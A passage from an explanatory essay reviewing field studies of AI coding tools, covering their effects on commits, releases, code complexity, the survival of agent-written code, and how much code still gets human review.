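The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the true gain could be zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference. Still, the result fits Cherny's remark that coding is not yet solved for big, complicated codebases.

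### From code to releases

A pull request is only one step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used Microsoft's internal records and traces in public code, such as the instruction files that Claude Code reads, to identify when each developer started using an AI tool. They matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because many developers in the same year would have been using AI without leaving a trace.

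The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit code alongside the developer.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
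| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that all the AI tools together, including agents that work unattended in the background, raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so people who rarely write code count as much as full-time programmers. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

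Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human work. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, this gives

Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount arriving from the previous stage, H is the human effort at this stage, and Y is the stage's output, all relative to their levels before AI. If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by 53% at the next stage, 30% at the one after and 19% at the third. Even unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by at most 59%.

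The model fits the autocomplete results well, but it predicts smaller gains from interactive agents than the researchers observed in files, commits and pull requests. They take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages. If so, the bottleneck is moving towards release as the tools improve, as people who think coding is largely solved would expect.

The same pattern could have other causes. Agents write wordier code, which would inflate the count of lines but wouldn't explain why releases rise so much less than commits. A project that releases once a month may keep that schedule and put twice as much in each release. Some of the additional commits may also repair mistakes in earlier ones, which would make the attenuation partly a maintenance problem. Demirer and colleagues count commits without sorting them into repairs and new work, so we can't tell from their results how much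 of the attenuation comes from repairs and how much from slow human review.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. The subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker raised them by about 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the rise in commits. The 20% rise in releases is less certain because it comes from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adoption.

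Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the resulting software. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. New Chrome extensions also multiplied without a rise in downloads.

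The additional apps may be poor, perhaps because AI speeds up coding but not testing and polishing. Or they may be good but go unnoticed, because people's attention and the space in search results have not grown. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Downloads measure demand, so a well-built app that nobody wants would look the same in these data as one that crashes. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much long-term maintenance happens.

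O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites a similar pattern in data from CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. Activity on the service rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. Builds may be failing more often because the code is worse, or because agents try out more unfinished changes.

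### Reverts and repairs

At the company that ordered a doubling of output, reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests as AI use grew. That share might have risen if AI-written changes were often bad. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while the number of all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts are a weak measure of long-term upkeep. A team usually reverts a change when it causes obvious trouble soon after the merge. Once other code depends on the change, undoing it would break that code too, so the team writes a repair instead. Code debt may never lead to a revert. For example, nobody would revert the special-case fix to `parse_duration`, because it works until somebody needs support for days.

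The study also counts reverts without tracing which changes they undid, so its results can't show whether the company reverted AI-written changes more often than others.

Bug fixes are more informative, but harder to interpret. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. The additional fixes could be for new AI-written code, or for old bugs that developers never had time for. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they tested this indirectly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their time on bug fixes.

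This test would miss repairs made by a colleague or made more than two weeks later. The study also does not measure outages or how long an engineer needs to understand the code.

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured the code itself in 806 open-source projects that had added configuration files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study used the date of the first such file as the date of adoption.

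For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had never added these files. They estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor from its age and its monthly activity over the previous six months, then matched each Cursor project with up to three others that had similar estimates and the same main programming language. Using several months of activity helped avoid matching a growing project with a declining one. The method works if the two groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor, and they did follow similar paths before adoption. Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adopting Cursor rather than of using AI at all.

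Commits rose by 55% in the first month after adoption and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Code complexity, measured by a tool that scores how hard code is to follow, was 42% higher on average after adoption, and warnings from automatic code checks were 30% higher. Both of these increases lasted, unlike the rise in commits.

Part of the 42% increase in complexity reflects a larger codebase. In a second model that allows for how fast each project was growing, Cursor was associated with a much smaller increase of 9%. That figure is better evidence that the code itself was more complicated.

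In the same model, higher complexity appears to slow later work. This is the cycle that critics predict, but it can't explain why the gain in speed vanished within two months, because the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain. They think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing the Cursor configuration, a sign that they were still using the tool.

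In the later company study, which has the same lead researcher, the gain grew for at least nine months. One reason may be that the company's management had ordered everyone to use AI, while volunteers can more easily give up a tool. Another may be that the models had improved a great deal. The Cursor data end in August 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5, and developers at the company increased their use of AI most steeply after that model came out. The company study did not measure complexity, so we don't know whether newer models avoid increasing it.

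### How long agents' code lasts

Some critics worry that teams merge AI-written code quickly and rewrite it soon after. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested this on 215 open-source projects that had merged both human and agent pull requests. They followed nearly 650,000 added lines from the merge until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025, which was at least five months after every merge.

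The study's hazard ratio is the rate at which people or agents changed surviving agent-written lines, divided by the same rate for human-written lines. When every pull request counted equally, the ratio was 0.83, so agent-written lines changed 17% more slowly than human-written lines in the same projects. The difference came from tools that a developer supervises, mainly GitHub Copilot and Codex. By the end of the study, 24% of the lines these tools wrote had changed, compared with 34.5% of human-written lines. The figure was 38% for Devin, Cognition's more autonomous agent, but the difference from human code within the same projects could be due to chance.

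The reasons for the changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human-written code.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes Xia and Miller's study of 182 projects, in which lines of code from agents and humans changed at about the same overall rate, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines lasted longer than those of every agent in their study.

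To find out why, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their own analysis. Some versions treated lines of code as independent, so a single commit that reformatted 10,000 lines counted as 10,000 separate events. When they treated lines this way, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 did, no more than would be expected by chance. Code from supervised tools lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every version.

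They repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and also found no significant difference in the overall rate. Whether agents' code needed more bug fixes depended on how they sorted the commits, so the claim that it does is plausible but unsettled.

These results count against the idea that teams quickly throw agents' code away. But survival is an ambiguous sign of quality. A line may last because it is correct and well placed, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because developers are afraid to touch it, which Storey lists as a symptom of lost understanding. A line in a popular feature may also change often because the project is thriving.

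The survival studies also include only code that the projects accepted, so they leave out patches like those that maintainers refused in METR's review. In every version of the analysis, human developers made most of the changes to agents' code. The pull requests date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do more of this maintenance.

### Who reviews the code now?

At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests more than tripled from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. He and colleagues report how the company coped:

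| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total roughly tripled, the number without human review must have grown about ninefold. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The records don't show whether those reviewers read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

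AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even after the researchers controlled for size and author. These pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came from busy reviewers or slower reading rather than extra rework.

Reviewers may be paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no trace of AI. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor. Some of the difference may come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review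 whether or not they use AI.

The company's experience is the best field evidence that AI review can replace some human review. Reverts did not rise as human review became rarer, as they should have if people had been catching many serious faults that the automatic reviewers missed. But late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically, and it may have picked the safer ones. Also, human reviewers are best placed to catch faults such as code that the next programmer will struggle to change, and these are the least likely to cause a revert within a few months.

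### What human work hides

Agents can fail often in benchmarks and still cause few visible failures in companies and open-source projects. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of its changes and another in 2%. If developers and reviewers catch every mistake, the merged code will be equally good, and reverts and survival rates will look the same. Only the time people spend checking and correcting will differ. An unattended agent would leave those mistakes in the code and build on them, as agents usually did in FeatureArc.

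The field studies still give considerable support to the view that coding is largely solved. Output rose substantially at one company, agents' code lasted about as long as human code in open-source projects, and the rapid breakdown that some critics feared did not happen. Teams don't need agents to be reliable on their own if checking the work takes much less effort than doing it by hand.

Some evidence also supports the critics, mostly about who does the remaining work. The company's gains were small in its older repositories, human developers made most of the later changes to open-source code written by agents, and the projects that adopted Cursor became more complex. The Cursor result is the most direct evidence of harm to the code, but it is also among the oldest.

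The bigger claim, that agents can maintain software without people, has hardly been tested in the field. At the company, people still directed the agents and reviewed about two-thirds of the pull requests. Less than a year had passed since the order to double output, which is too short a time to see whether code that nobody read carefully will cause problems for the engineers or agents who have to change it later.
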